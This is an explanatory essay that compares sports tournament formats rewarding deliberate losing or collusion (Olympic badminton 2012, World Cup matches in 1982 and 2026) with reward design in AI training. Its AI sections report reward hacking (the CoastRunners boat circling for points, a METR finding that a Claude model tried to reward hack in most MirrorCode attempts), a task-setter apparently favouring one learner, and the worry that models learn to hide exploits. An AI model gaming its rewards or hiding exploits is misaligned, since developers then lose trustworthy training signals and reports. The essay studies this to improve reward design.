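# What Sports Tournaments That Reward Losing Teach About Designing Training Rewards for AI

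## How a prize rule or a training reward can pay for the wrong thing

A sports tournament is a set of matches with rules that turn the results into a ranking and the ranking into prizes. A prize may be money, a trophy, a place in a better competition or the right to go on playing. Most tournaments use a round-robin, a knockout or a mixture of the two. In a round-robin every team plays every other team, so four teams play six matches. In a knockout the loser of each match goes out, so four teams need only two semi-finals and a final. Large competitions often begin with a group stage of small round-robins, and the best teams from each group go on to a knockout stage. Devriesere, Csató and Goossens (2025) give the football World Cup as a well-known example in *Tournament design*, a review of research on tournament formats.

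### When winning should pay

Whether both sides in a match want to win depends on the prizes. Researchers call a rule incentive compatible (many papers say "strategyproof") if no participant can ever get a better outcome by performing worse. Tanking is losing or underperforming on purpose because the rules reward it.

The definition needs some care, because teams play matches one at a time and collect the prizes at the end. Banchio and Munro (2021), in *Targeting in Tournaments with Dynamic Incentives*, therefore compare a team's prospects after a win and after a loss, and require the comparison to come out right after every possible run of earlier results. Write $h$ for the results so far and $V$ for the prize a team can expect on average, given all the ways the remaining matches could go. The rule is incentive compatible if

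$$V(\text{win} \mid h) \;\geq\; V(\text{loss} \mid h)$$

for every team and every $h$. Equality is enough, since Banchio and Munro assume that an indifferent team tries its best. A single $h$ at which the inequality fails makes the whole rule incentive incompatible, however unlikely that $h$ may be. Csató (2021), in *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility*, finds this all-or-nothing verdict too coarse for practical use and estimates by simulation how often the bad situations would arise.

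Suppose four teams, A, B, C and D, play a round-robin with three points for a win and no draws. Only the match between A and B is left. A and B have each beaten C and D, and C has beaten D, so A and B have 6 points, C has 3 and D has 0. The organiser pays 100 for first place in the final table and 60 for second. A gets 100 by winning and 60 by losing, so the inequality holds. More generally, Dagaev and Sonin (2013) point out that when only one tournament is under way, no reasonable ranking rule can leave a team better off for losing.

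Now the organiser drops those prizes and adds semi-finals, in which first plays fourth and second plays third, and pays 100 to each team that reaches the final. C will finish third and D fourth, whatever happens between A and B. But D's best player, who missed the group matches through injury, will be back for the semi-final. A estimates that it has a 0.4 chance of beating D and a 0.7 chance of beating C.

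| Result of A against B | A's place | Semi-final opponent | A's expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 1st | D | 0.4 × 100 = 40 |
| A loses | 2nd | C | 0.7 × 100 = 70 |

A loss is now worth 30 more than a win. The table still gives three points for a win and ranks the better record higher, but the semi-finals are arranged as if the fourth-placed team were the easiest opponent, and for A it is the harder one. B may have made the same calculation, and then both teams will try to lose. Letting only the group winner advance would remove the incentive to lose. According to a 2017 theorem by Vong, which Csató describes as strongly restrictive, no weaker rule is enough for multi-stage tournaments in general. This rule has a serious drawback, since a strong team that shares a group with the favourite is then eliminated early.

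### Three reasons to lose, and collusion

Csató (2019), in *On the design of multi-stage tournaments when some results are carried over*, distinguishes three situations in which a team might prefer to lose. First, losing may help it next season. North American leagues hold a draft, in which clubs take turns choosing new players. Weak clubs choose early, so a club with nothing left to play for has a reason to finish lower. Second, losing may get the team an easier opponent later in the same tournament, as with team A above. Third, the rules may be so badly designed that losing leaves the team strictly better off. Csató considers the third situation the most serious. Leagues favour weak clubs in the draft deliberately, and a team that loses to get an easier opponent gains only on average (A could still lose to C), whereas a badly designed rule can make the gain certain.

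Such a rule can look harmless, as it did at the 2014 European men's handball championship. The top three teams in each group of four advanced to a second group stage and carried forward their results against each other, but not their results against the eliminated team. In one group, Serbia had beaten Poland by one goal and Russia had beaten Serbia by two, so Poland had to beat Russia to survive. If France also beat Serbia, Poland, Russia and Serbia would each have one win against the other two, and goal difference in those matches would decide which of them was eliminated. A Polish win by one or two goals would eliminate Serbia, and Poland would keep the two points it earned against Russia. A win by four or more would eliminate Russia instead, so Poland would lose those points and carry forward only its defeats by Serbia and France.

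Poland led 23–18 in the 52nd minute and won 24–22. France beat Serbia, and Serbia was eliminated. Csató says only that the incentives may have influenced events, and late recoveries by the losing side are fairly common in handball. The rule was at fault either way, because it gave Poland a reason to win by less, though not to lose. An incentive compatible rule has to exclude both incentives. Csató shows that organisers can do this by carrying forward every result, including those against eliminated teams. Carrying forward half of all the points also works, and in simulations it hardly changed how well the tournament identified the strong teams.

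Poland could act on its incentive without another team's help. Collusion, a fourth way for a rule to fail, takes two or more participants, who act with or without an explicit agreement to produce a result that suits them at another's expense. The inequality above does not exclude collusion, because it compares a team's win with the same team's loss and does not cover results that suit both sides. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (2024) opens with an example of deliberate losing, by badminton pairs at the 2012 Olympics, and one of suspected collusion, between West Germany and Austria at the 1982 World Cup.

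The 1999 Cricket World Cup carried results forward much as the handball championship did, which gave Australia a reason to win slowly against the West Indies (Kendall and Lenten, 2016, *When Sports Rules Go Awry*). Australia had lost to New Zealand and was about to beat the West Indies, so it stood to gain if the West Indies went through with it instead of New Zealand. The tie-breaker was net run rate, which measures how fast a team scores compared with its opponents, and a slow Australian win would hurt the West Indies' rate least. Australia took 14 overs and four balls (an over is six balls) to score the last 24 of the 111 runs it needed. Kendall and Lenten find no proof that the captains cooperated. If there was a plan, it failed, because New Zealand beat Scotland the next day just fast enough to qualify.

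Their paper surveys the unintended effects of rules sport by sport, and tanking is only one of them. In the National Hockey League, for example, a win earned two points and a tie earned each team one. From the 1999–2000 season, the league also gave a point to the team that lost in overtime, hoping to discourage defensive overtime play. A match won in overtime now gave the two teams three points in total, while a match won in normal time gave them two. Overtime became more exciting, as the league had hoped. But teams with level scores also had a shared reason to play safe in the last minutes of normal time, and more matches went to overtime.

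Tennis officials dealt with a loophole before it did much damage. When a player withdrew late from a tournament, the place went to the highest-ranked player who had lost in the last qualifying round. A top-ranked qualifier who could count on a withdrawal therefore had little reason to win that round. Since 2006 the Grand Slam tournaments have drawn lots among the four highest-ranked losers, so the highest-ranked loser has a one in four chance of getting in when there is one vacancy.

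Kendall and Lenten trace such cases to a difference in aims. Administrators want entertainment, profit and growth for the sport, while an athlete mostly wants to win and may feel that making the game attractive is the administrators' job. They say the flaws survive until somebody exploits them because a governing body can seldom test a rule change in practice, and a trial would probably not reveal every case where the rule goes wrong. They conclude that any rule that gives an incentive to tank is a poor one. They count losing as tanking only when it is a means to a later benefit, which excludes a champion that rests its players once the title is safe.

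### Paying a model by its score

AI developers face a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a model tries actions and receives a numerical score, and training adjusts the model towards actions that scored well. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot earns a positive score for placing the mug in the sink and a negative one for breaking it. The reward function is the rule that turns behaviour into the score. The policy is the model's rule for choosing what to do in each situation; the robot's might include carrying any mug it holds towards the sink. For large language models, the score may come from human judgements, another AI model or an automatic checker of mathematics or code (*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026).

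The intended objective is what the designer wants, and the reward function is at best a good stand-in for it. Reward hacking means getting a high score from the reward function by behaviour that fails the intended objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition and explains it with the example of a cleaning robot. The robot's owner wants the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen clean and values each room at 1. A reward function that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is incomplete but safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. A function that rewards only the attic is unsafe, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

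Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average totals that a policy earns under each function. Small changes in what the owner wants can decide the matter. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a robot that earns a flat 1 per room cannot go wrong in this sense. Raise the kitchen's value to 3, and the same flat payment favours the attic and bedroom together (score 2, worth 2.5) over the kitchen alone (score 1, worth 3).

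The condition resembles incentive compatibility, in that better performance must never earn less. It is very hard to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may choose actions at random and all such policies are considered, two reward functions avoid being hackable only when they rank all policies in the same order or when one of them gives every policy the same total reward. They concede that their definition is conservative, since a pair counts as hackable if any improvement in score could go with worse performance, even if training is unlikely to find it.

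Trained models do find ways to earn reward without doing the intended task. Dharna and colleagues retell the best-known case, which involved a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Researchers used the in-game score as the reward and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, but players also score by hitting targets along the course. The trained model steered into a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, repeatedly catching fire. Its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players. The same reward function might have worked on a course without the lagoon, so a developer has to examine the reward together with the environment, just as the organiser in the four-team example has to examine the points table together with the semi-finals.

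The problem persists in more capable models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a report covering February and March 2026 by METR, which evaluates AI models. The report found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode.

### The two design problems side by side

A tournament organiser wants effort in every match but rewards final position, much as an AI developer wants good work but rewards a score. Both would reward what they want directly if it were practical. Teams cannot prove that they played honestly, as Csató remarks, so an organiser must judge them mostly by results. Developers can sometimes detect the outcome they want and still be unable to train on it. In NetHack, a dungeon game, a program can easily tell when a player has won, but wins are so rare that a reward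 for winning alone gives a model nothing to learn from. Developers therefore commonly train on the game's running score. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon killing monsters and made no progress towards winning. For language models, Rogero lists user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation and passed tests as one for working code.

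Something like collusion can also occur in AI training, at least when several models train together. A method called PAIRED uses one model to set tasks for two learners. The task-setter and the stronger learner are both rewarded for the gap between the two learners' scores. This should lead the task-setter to choose tasks that one learner can do but the other still finds hard. When researchers used the method to train models to control simulated robots, the task-setter appeared to tell the learners apart, pushing much harder against one and making things easy for the other. Dharna and colleagues add that nobody worked out exactly how it told them apart.

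Similarities between tournament rules and AI training rewards have drawn little attention because the two literatures developed separately. Devriesere and colleagues place tournament design between operational research and sports economics. Writers on AI have tended to draw comparisons from outside sport. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for instance, compares reward hacking to corporations finding immoral but legal ways to make a profit. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* mentions unsportsmanlike use of technicalities, but only in passing.

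The comparison with sport could be worth studying in detail because sport has written rules, recorded matches and theorems about when a rule can be exploited. Those theorems are about teams that know the rules and choose their effort accordingly, and it is an open question how closely a trained model resembles such a team. We can test the comparison by taking each sporting case with the theorem that explains it and checking which of the theorem's assumptions still hold for a model in training.

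## Olympic badminton 2012: losing to choose the next opponent

A situation much like the four-team example, in which A and B both wanted to lose, arose at the London Olympics. In two women's doubles matches at Wembley Arena on the evening of 31 July 2012, neither pair seemed to want to win.

The format was new. The first five Olympic badminton tournaments had been straight knockouts, as Rin, in *Round Robin, a cycle of controversies?*, explains, and for London the organisers added a group stage. Sixteen pairs played in four groups of four, and the top two in each group went through to the quarter-finals. The organisers had fixed the quarter-finals in advance:

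| Half of the draw | Quarter-final | Quarter-final |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | Winner of A v runner-up of C | Winner of B v runner-up of D |
| Lower | Winner of C v runner-up of A | Winner of D v runner-up of B |

The two best pairs in the world were Chinese. Wang Xiaoli and Yu Yang, the world champions, were in group A, and Tian Qing and Zhao Yunlei, ranked second, were in group D. If both pairs won their groups, they could meet only in the final. But on the morning of 31 July, the Danish pair Kamilla Rytter Juhl and Christinna Pedersen beat Tian and Zhao 22–20, 21–12. Three pairs in group D finished with two wins and one loss each, and the tie-breakers put the Danes first and Tian and Zhao second. That sent Tian and Zhao into the upper half of the knockout draw, where the winner of group A would also play.

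### What each pair could gain by losing

The last match in group A was between Wang and Yu and the South Koreans Jung Kyung-eun and Kim Ha-na. Both pairs had won their first two matches and had already qualified. The winners could expect to meet Tian and Zhao in the semi-final, while the losers could not meet them before the final. Wang and Yu had a further reason to lose, because keeping the two Chinese pairs apart until the final meant China could win both gold and silver.

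The Koreans won, so Wang and Yu finished second in group A and would play the winner of group C in the quarter-final. The last match in group C was between another South Korean pair, Ha Jung-eun and Kim Min-jung, and the Indonesians Greysia Polii and Meiliana Jauhari. Both pairs had already qualified. The losers would play Jung and Kim Ha-na instead of the world champions. Ha and Kim Min-jung had a less clear incentive to lose than the Indonesians, because they would then face their compatriots.

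One surprising result in group D had therefore given pairs in two other groups a reason to lose. The pairs were not colluding, because each wanted its opponents to win.

Some invented probabilities show how large the gain could be for Wang and Yu. Suppose that they have an even chance against Tian and Zhao, and that each of these two pairs has a 0.8 chance of beating anyone else. If Wang and Yu win group A, they win their quarter-final with probability 0.8. They then meet Tian and Zhao with probability 0.8 and a weaker pair otherwise, so their chance of winning the semi-final is

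$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.56.$$

If Wang and Yu win the group match, they reach the final with probability 0.8 × 0.56, or about 0.45, and face a pair they beat 80% of the time. If they lose it, they reach the final by beating two weaker pairs, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Tian and Zhao also reach the final with probability 0.64, so once Wang and Yu are there, their chance of winning is 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.8, or about 0.61.

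| Group match | Reach the final | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yu win | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Wang and Yu lose | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Losing mainly raises Wang and Yu's chance of silver. Their chance of gold rises only a little, because they may still have to beat Tian and Zhao, although other pairs now have two chances to knock Tian and Zhao out first. The Chinese team benefits more, since the loss raises the probability of an all-Chinese final from zero to 0.41.

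The calculation treats all the other pairs as equally strong, but the winner of group C should be a harder opponent than the runner-up. If Wang and Yu's chance of beating the group C winner fell below about 0.74, losing would no longer improve their chance of gold. Below 0.56, losing would also make them less likely to reach the final. Winning a group usually earns an easier quarter-final, but on these numbers that reward was too small to remove the incentive to lose.

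### The matches and the disqualifications

Hearn reported the first match for a badminton news site in *OLYMPICS Day 4*. No rally in the first game lasted more than four shots. The first 22 rallies included seven service errors and four bad mistakes returning serve. The umpire then switched off the microphone and spoke to both pairs, and the players then hit six more serves in a row out or into the net. With the Koreans leading 16–12, the tournament referee, Torsten Berg, came on court and threatened both pairs with disqualification. The second game was less blatant, though the Chinese still made more than a dozen amateurish errors. The Koreans won 21–14, 21–11 in 23 minutes, according to the BBC's *Olympics badminton* (2012).

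During the group C match, Berg returned and showed the black card, which signals disqualification, but withdrew it when the Indonesians protested. Ha and Kim Min-jung won 18–21, 21–14, 21–12.

The Badminton World Federation (BWF) held a disciplinary hearing the next morning and disqualified all four pairs. It had charged them under two sections of its code of conduct for players (BWF, *London 2012*, 2012). Section 4.5 covers "not using one's best efforts to win a match", and section 4.16 covers conduct that is clearly abusive or harmful to the sport. The federation rejected a South Korean appeal, and Indonesia withdrew its own.

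The pairs that had finished third and fourth in groups A and C took the vacant places. Canada's Alexandra Bruce and Michelle Li had lost all three group matches but reached the semi-finals. They lost the bronze-medal match to Valeria Sorokina and Nina Vislova of Russia, who had also gone through only because of the disqualifications. Tian and Zhao, whose earlier defeat had led other pairs to try to lose, won the gold medal.

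### Why two places per group cause the problem

Something similar had happened in football at the 1998 South-East Asian championship, then called the Tiger Cup. Thailand and Indonesia met in their last group match after both had reached the semi-finals. The winner would have to travel to another city to play the hosts, Vietnam, while the other team could stay and play Singapore. The Indonesian defender Mursyid Effendi deliberately scored an own goal. FIFA, football's world governing body, fined both teams and banned Effendi from international football for life.

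Both tournaments sent two teams from each group to a knockout stage with fixed pairings. Pauly (2014), in *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?*, took up the London case and asked whether a different second stage could remove the incentive to lose. Pauly's theorem concerns three requirements:

1. The rules treat the groups alike, so that no team benefits from being in one group rather than another.
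2. A team that beats every other team wins the tournament. (Such a team is called a Condorcet winner.)
3. The rules are incentive compatible, with the title as the only prize.

If the first stage consists of round-robin groups and the top two teams in each group advance, no second stage can meet all three. The theorem covers every format of this kind, so rearranging London's quarter-finals would not have been enough.

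A group winner is supposed to be rewarded with a lower-placed opponent, but as in the four-team example, that opponent is sometimes the stronger team. According to University of Groningen's *Losing at the World Cup could be an advantage* (2014), Pauly proved part of his result by writing the formats and the requirements as mathematical formulas and having a computer check which formats met the requirements.

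An organiser can easily meet the requirements by giving something up. For example, the organiser could pick the champion at random from the four teams that qualify from two groups. No team would then gain by finishing second, but a team that won every match might miss the title. A single final between the two group winners would meet all three requirements, but the runners-up would no longer go through.

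*Strategic manipulation in tournament games* (Vong, 2017) reached a similar conclusion for tournaments with any number of group stages. In the model, players want to get as far as possible and can choose how hard to try in each match. Full effort is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by being the only one to try less, exactly when only the top player in each group advances. The same rule is necessary and sufficient to prevent players from manipulating which of them qualify.

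A team cannot gain by dropping to second place if second place is worth nothing. When the top two qualify, Vong finds that players may benefit from making no effort even if effort would not tire them, so the incentive to lose does not depend on wanting to save energy. Vong also finds that dividing the prizes differently may have little effect on how hard players try, so a larger reward for the champion would not reliably solve the problem.

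The singles events in London also began with groups, but only the group winners advanced. Rin describes that format as more or less immune to the problem. But in the doubles, it would have eliminated Tian and Zhao, who were good enough to win the tournament, after the group stage.

### Losing to save effort

After the first match, Yu told reporters that the Chinese pair had already qualified and wanted to save energy for the knockout stage. Saving energy is a different motive from choosing an opponent, but it can also make losing advantageous. In *Strategic Manipulations in Round-Robin Tournaments*, Sela, Krumer and Megidish (2020) found an incentive to lose within a single group of four equally strong players.

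Their model has two equal prizes, which could be two places in the next stage. In every match the player who makes the greater effort wins, but both players bear the cost of their effort. Matches take place one at a time. Suppose that player 1 has beaten player 2 and player 3 has beaten player 4. Player 1 now plays player 3, and then player 2 plays player 4. In the last round player 1 plays player 4, and then player 2 plays player 3. Let each prize be worth 1. (The paper uses 1/2, which changes the scale and nothing else.)

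If player 1 beats player 3, player 4 goes on to beat player 2. Player 4 then has one win and a real chance of a prize, so tries hard against player 1. Player 1 can try hard too or accept that they will probably lose. Either way, player 1's expected payoff minus effort is 2/3.

If player 1 loses to player 3, player 2 goes on to beat player 4. Player 4 now has no wins and no hope of a prize, and stops trying. Player 1 gets a second win almost for nothing and waits for the match between players 2 and 3. Player 2 wins it with probability 3/4, which leaves three players with two wins each and two prizes to share by lot, so player 1 has a 2/3 chance of a prize. If player 3 wins instead, player 1 is sure of one. The expected payoff is

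$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 = \tfrac{3}{4},$$

which is more than the 2/3 that player 1 could expect after a win. Losing is useful here because it takes away the next opponent's reason to fight.

Sela and colleagues had found no such incentive in an earlier study of the same tournament with only one prize, because one win is then never enough to let a player relax. They suggest making the schedule depend on the results, so that the two first-round winners play each other after the other second-round match has finished and can no longer affect it.

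The gain is only a twelfth of a prize, and players must work out all the later matches in advance to get it, which few athletes seem likely to do. Saving energy also doesn't fully explain the match in London. It could explain why Wang and Yu did not try, but their opponents served into the net as well, and both pairs knew where the winners would go in the draw.

### Who was to blame

Gail Emms, who won an Olympic silver medal for Britain in 2004, told the BBC that the behaviour was unacceptable and that the crowd had paid to watch. The Chinese Olympic Committee opposed it as a breach of sporting spirit. South Korea's coach, Sung Han-kook, said the Chinese had started it. South Korea's national association later punished its four players too. In the critics' view, a player owes her opponents and the spectators her best effort in every match, whatever the draw.

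Others blamed the organisers. Gill (2012), in *Badminton scandal*, argued that something is wrong with a game if the best tactics for winning gold get a player disqualified. Rin similarly argues that the players were trying as hard as they could to win a medal, and the format made losing the way to do it. Rin also quotes the computer scientists Jason Hartline and Robert Kleinberg, who wrote about the case using mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested behaviour leads to a good result. Their standard is incentive compatibility, which they say a straight knockout, the format badminton had just abandoned, always meets.

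The case against the federation is stronger because the organisers already knew about the loophole and had a partial remedy. At the 2008 Thomas Cup, the world men's team championship, South Korea used four singles players in doubles matches and three doubles players in singles. Rin calls this a blatant effort to finish bottom of the group and avoid China until the final. The federation found no evidence that the players had lost on purpose, but it decided to hold the knockout draw after the group matches in later group competitions. The Olympic doubles in London did not follow that practice.

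The players did break a rule, though, which raises the question of whether such a rule could solve the problem without a new format. A duty of best effort has the advantage of covering loopholes nobody foresaw. If the punishment is severe enough, it can also remove the incentive to lose. With the invented probabilities above, a 30% risk of disqualification would cancel the better chance of reaching the final, and a risk of about 8% would cancel the better chance of gold.

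Punishing players for losing on purpose depends on detecting it. Berg could act in London because the players made almost no attempt to hide what they were doing. Microsoft's *If you're going to throw a badminton match* (2012), a post on one of the company's developer blogs, concluded that players should be less obvious about it. If a pair played long rallies and narrowly missed the line, it would be very hard to prove they were trying to lose. Punishing only the clumsy cases may mainly teach players to hide it better, and AI developers have a similar worry about penalising only the exploits they catch.

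### Drawing the opponents later

The federation changed the format in November 2012 but kept the group stage. According to the Deccan Herald, the federation said it would hold a second draw for all pairs that finished second in their groups, while group winners would have fixed positions. It said this would "eliminate any player's thoughts about actively trying to lose".

BWF's *Mechanics of the Olympic Draw* (2016) describes how the new system worked at the Rio Olympics. The winners of groups A and D went to opposite ends of the draw. Officials drew lots to place the winners of B and C in the other two quarters, then drew the runners-up, keeping pairs from the same group apart.

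A pair can no longer pick a particular opponent under this system, but it may still have a reason to lose. We can apply the new draw to the London groups, assuming that its rule for keeping pairs apart only stops a runner-up from playing the winner of its own group in the quarter-final. There are then nine ways to place the four runners-up, which we can treat as equally likely. If Wang and Yu won group A, they would have a 2/3 chance of being in the same half of the draw as Tian and Zhao. If they lost and finished second, the chance would be only 2/9. A stricter draw that put pairs from the same group in opposite halves would strengthen the incentive to lose, because Tian and Zhao would always be in the same half as the winner of group A and the opposite half from its runner-up, just as in 2012.

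With a late draw, the pairs in group C would also have had a reason to lose. Wang and Yu and Tian and Zhao would both have been among the runners-up, so the winner of group C would have had a 2/3 chance of playing one of them in the quarter-final. The runner-up would have had no chance of playing either, because runners-up play group winners. The Microsoft post had already warned in August 2012 that random seeding could leave a reason to lose. Before a late draw, pairs don't know which runner-up they could face, but they can still see whether the strongest pairs finished first or second. A late draw works well when group winners are generally the stronger pairs, which was not the case in London.

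Playing all the last group matches at the same time would give teams less information about their next opponents. Group D had finished hours before the evening matches, so everybody knew where Tian and Zhao would be in the knockout draw. But simultaneous matches would not remove the problem either, according to the University of Groningen's account of Pauly's theorem, because teams can still guess what is likely to happen elsewhere. Broadcasters are also an obstacle, since they want to show the matches one after another.

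Csató (2022), in *Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments*, measured how much an organiser could reduce that risk by scheduling alone. The test case was the 2022 men's football World Cup, which had eight groups arranged in four pairs. The winner of each group played the runner-up of the partner group, and one group in each pair finished before the other played its last matches. Teams in the later group therefore knew which opponent they would face if they finished first or second.

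Csató simulated the tournament a million times, estimating each team's strength from its Elo rating, which is based on past results. The leader of the later group had an opportunity to tank when the runner-up in the earlier group had a higher rating than that group's winner, and the leader could drop to second by conceding no more than five extra goals. The probability of this averaged 25.6% for each pair of groups, or about one opportunity per tournament.

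Csató proposed running such simulations on the day of the draw, then choosing which groups to pair, which of them should finish first and which matches should come last. The best combination reduced the probability to 23.2%, from 26.0% when everything was chosen at random. A second measure, which gives more weight to an opportunity when the easier opponent is much weaker and few goals are needed, fell by 30%. So scheduling can remove some of the strongest temptations, but most of the opportunities remain.

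The simulation is also limited to comparing the next opponents, as Csató acknowledges, while a team may care more about whom it would meet later. In the group A match in London, for example, both pairs were thinking about whom they would meet after the quarter-final.

Csató concludes that organisers need more fundamental changes. One is to let the teams with the best group results choose their opponents, so that finishing higher gives a team more options. In a World Cup, this would either lengthen the tournament or require extra restrictions that make it less fair. Teams that played their last group match later would also have an advantage.

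## World Cup groups in 1982 and 2026: results that suit both teams

Both badminton pairs in London wanted to lose, but only one could, so they were still opponents. When one result suits both teams, they can collude. The best-known case in football is the match between West Germany and Austria in Gijón, Spain, on 25 June 1982.

### West Germany v Austria, 1982

This was the last match in a World Cup group of four, from which the top two teams advanced. A win earned two points and a draw one. Goal difference (goals scored minus goals conceded) separated teams with equal points. Algeria had begun by beating West Germany 2–1, which Chater, Arrondel and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing match-fixing*, describe as the first World Cup defeat of a European team by an African one. Algeria then lost 2–0 to Austria and, on 24 June, beat Chile 3–2. That was Algeria's last match, so West Germany and Austria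 started the next day with this table in front of them:

| Team | Played | Points | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 2 | 4 | +3 |
| Algeria | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| West Germany | 2 | 2 | +2 |
| Chile | 3 | 0 | −5 |

A German win would leave three teams on four points, and the margin would decide which of them went out.

| Result in Gijón | Teams that advance |
|---|---|
| Austrian win or draw | Austria and Algeria |
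| German win by one or two goals | West Germany and Austria |
| German win by three | West Germany, with goals scored deciding between Austria and Algeria |
| German win by four or more | West Germany and Algeria |

Chater and colleagues point out that the modern system of three points for a win would not have helped. Austria and Algeria would have had six points each, and West Germany could still have reached six by winning.

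Horst Hrubesch put West Germany ahead in the tenth minute, and a 1–0 result would send both teams through. West Germany did not need another goal, and conceding one would have eliminated it. Austria could have won the group by equalising, but if it attacked and conceded twice more, it might not have advanced. Each team therefore had a reason to defend, whatever the other did.

According to Chater and colleagues, both teams almost stopped playing for the remaining 80 minutes while the Spanish crowd booed. The journalist Rob Smyth, reviewing the match for the Irish Times, thought this exaggerated. He found the ten minutes after the goal lively, with two good German chances, and noted that an Austrian player broke into the penalty area as late as the 77th minute. After half-time, though, the teams mostly passed the ball around in their own halves. Three of the starting players also had an innocent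 reason to avoid tackles, because another yellow card would have kept them out of the next match. Almost everyone involved denied there was an agreement. The Austrian player Reinhold Hintermaier said that the situation "somehow took on a life of its own".

Algeria protested, but FIFA decided that neither team had broken a rule. The badminton pairs in London had obviously been trying to lose, but a football team that keeps the ball in its own half to protect a lead is doing what many teams do every week. FIFA changed the schedule instead of punishing anyone, and since 1986 the last two matches in each group have kicked off at the same time.

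### What simultaneous matches change

If Algeria had played Chile at the same time, Austria could not have been sure that a 1–0 defeat was good enough, because an Algerian win by three goals would have eliminated Austria. When matches are simultaneous, teams do not know the exact result they need, so an arrangement based on goal difference is risky. Chater and colleagues simulated last-round matches in groups of four and found that draws were the only remaining opportunities for collusion.

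A draw guarantees that both teams advance if they have four points each before the last round and the other two teams have one point each. The draw takes the leaders to five points, and the other teams can reach at most four. Csató and Gyimesi (2026) give Germany against the United States in 2014 as an example in *Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments*. They estimate that about 1.1% of last-round matches offered both teams a safe result like this under the format that FIFA used until 2022.

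Teams can also follow the other match while they play. At the 2018 World Cup, Japan was losing 1–0 to Poland, which was already out, when Senegal conceded a goal to Colombia in the 74th minute of the other match. That left Japan level with Senegal on points, goal difference and goals scored, and ahead only because it had received two fewer yellow cards. Japan and Poland stopped attacking each other, even though one Senegalese goal would have eliminated Japan. *Risk of Collusion* (Guyon, 2020) counts this as tacit collusion, along with the last minutes of a 1–1 draw between Peru and Colombia in a 2017 World Cup qualifier. After that match, the Colombian captain, Radamel Falcao, admitted he had discussed a draw with opponents on the pitch.

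The tie-breaker also matters. If teams in the European Championship finish with equal points, they are ranked first on head-to-head results, which count only the matches between those teams. In 2004 Sweden and Denmark had four points each and played each other in the last round, while Italy had two points and played Bulgaria, which had none. If Sweden and Denmark drew and Italy won, all three would have five points. Their matches against each other would all be draws, so the goals scored in those matches would separate them. Italy had drawn 0–0 with Denmark and 1–1 with Sweden, which gave it one goal. A 2–2 draw would give Denmark two and Sweden three, so Italy would go out however many goals it scored against Bulgaria.

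The match ended 2–2. Both teams denied any wrongdoing, and Guyon says they seemed to attack without restraint. If overall goal difference had been the first tie-breaker, Italy could have passed Denmark with a big enough win, and no draw would have been safe for both teams. In *On head-to-head results as tie-breaker and consequent opportunities for collusion*, Csató (2022) simulated the 2024 European championship and found that head-to-head tie-breaking raised the probability of a match open to collusion by 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points. Rescheduling the matches hardly reduced this. Csató urged organisers to follow FIFA, which then put goal difference first, but FIFA switched to head-to-head results for the 2026 World Cup.

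### Austria v Algeria, 2026

The 2026 tournament had 48 teams in 12 groups of four. The top two teams in each group and the eight best third-placed teams advanced, for a total of 32. Third-placed teams therefore competed for places with those in other groups, and the groups did not all finish at the same time.

Iran finished third in group G and had to wait. The last group to finish was group J, where Austria and Algeria met in Kansas City on 27 June. They had three points each behind Argentina, with Austria ahead on goal difference. Both teams knew what every result would mean, including the next opponent:

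| Result | Austria | Algeria | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria wins | 2nd, plays Spain | Out | Through |
| Draw | 2nd, plays Spain | 3rd, plays Switzerland | Out |
| Algeria wins | Out | 2nd, plays Spain | Through |

Argentina's match kicked off at the same time, but that didn't protect Iran, which had already finished its group matches, as Algeria had in 1982. Neither Austria nor Algeria needed a win. Austria would play Spain whether it won or drew. A draw was arguably better for Algeria, because a win would have meant playing Spain, the European champion, instead of Switzerland.

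Csató and Gyimesi use a simple measure of such incentives. Let $P$ be a team's probability of advancing after each result. At 0–0, the possible gain and loss from attacking are

$$G = P(\text{win}) - P(\text{draw}), \qquad L = P(\text{draw}) - P(\text{loss}).$$

Csató and Gyimesi expect a team to defend when $L$ is greater than $G$. For both Austria and Algeria, $G$ was 0 and $L$ was 1, so the incentive to defend was as strong as it can be. The match would score 100 on their scale from 0 to 100. They give Argentina against Poland in 2022 as an example of a match where both teams had good reason to defend, and it scores 43.

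Afrik-Foot's *Algérie 3-3 Autriche* (2026) says that nobody had expected anything but a friendly 0–0. *Austria, Algeria advance to round of 32 after 3-3 thriller, Iran out* (2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that the first 20 minutes were flat and that spectators booed during a drinks break. Marko Arnautovic then scored for Austria in the 28th minute, and Rafik Belghali equalised just before half-time. Marcel Sabitzer put Austria ahead again in the 55th minute, but Riyad Mahrez made it 2–2 five minutes later. Both teams slowed down after the second drinks break.

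With about a minute of stoppage time left, Mahrez scored again, which would have knocked Austria out. Moments later Sasa Kalajdzic headed in a cross to make it 3–3. The draw sent both teams through and eliminated Iran. Both coaches denied any collusion.

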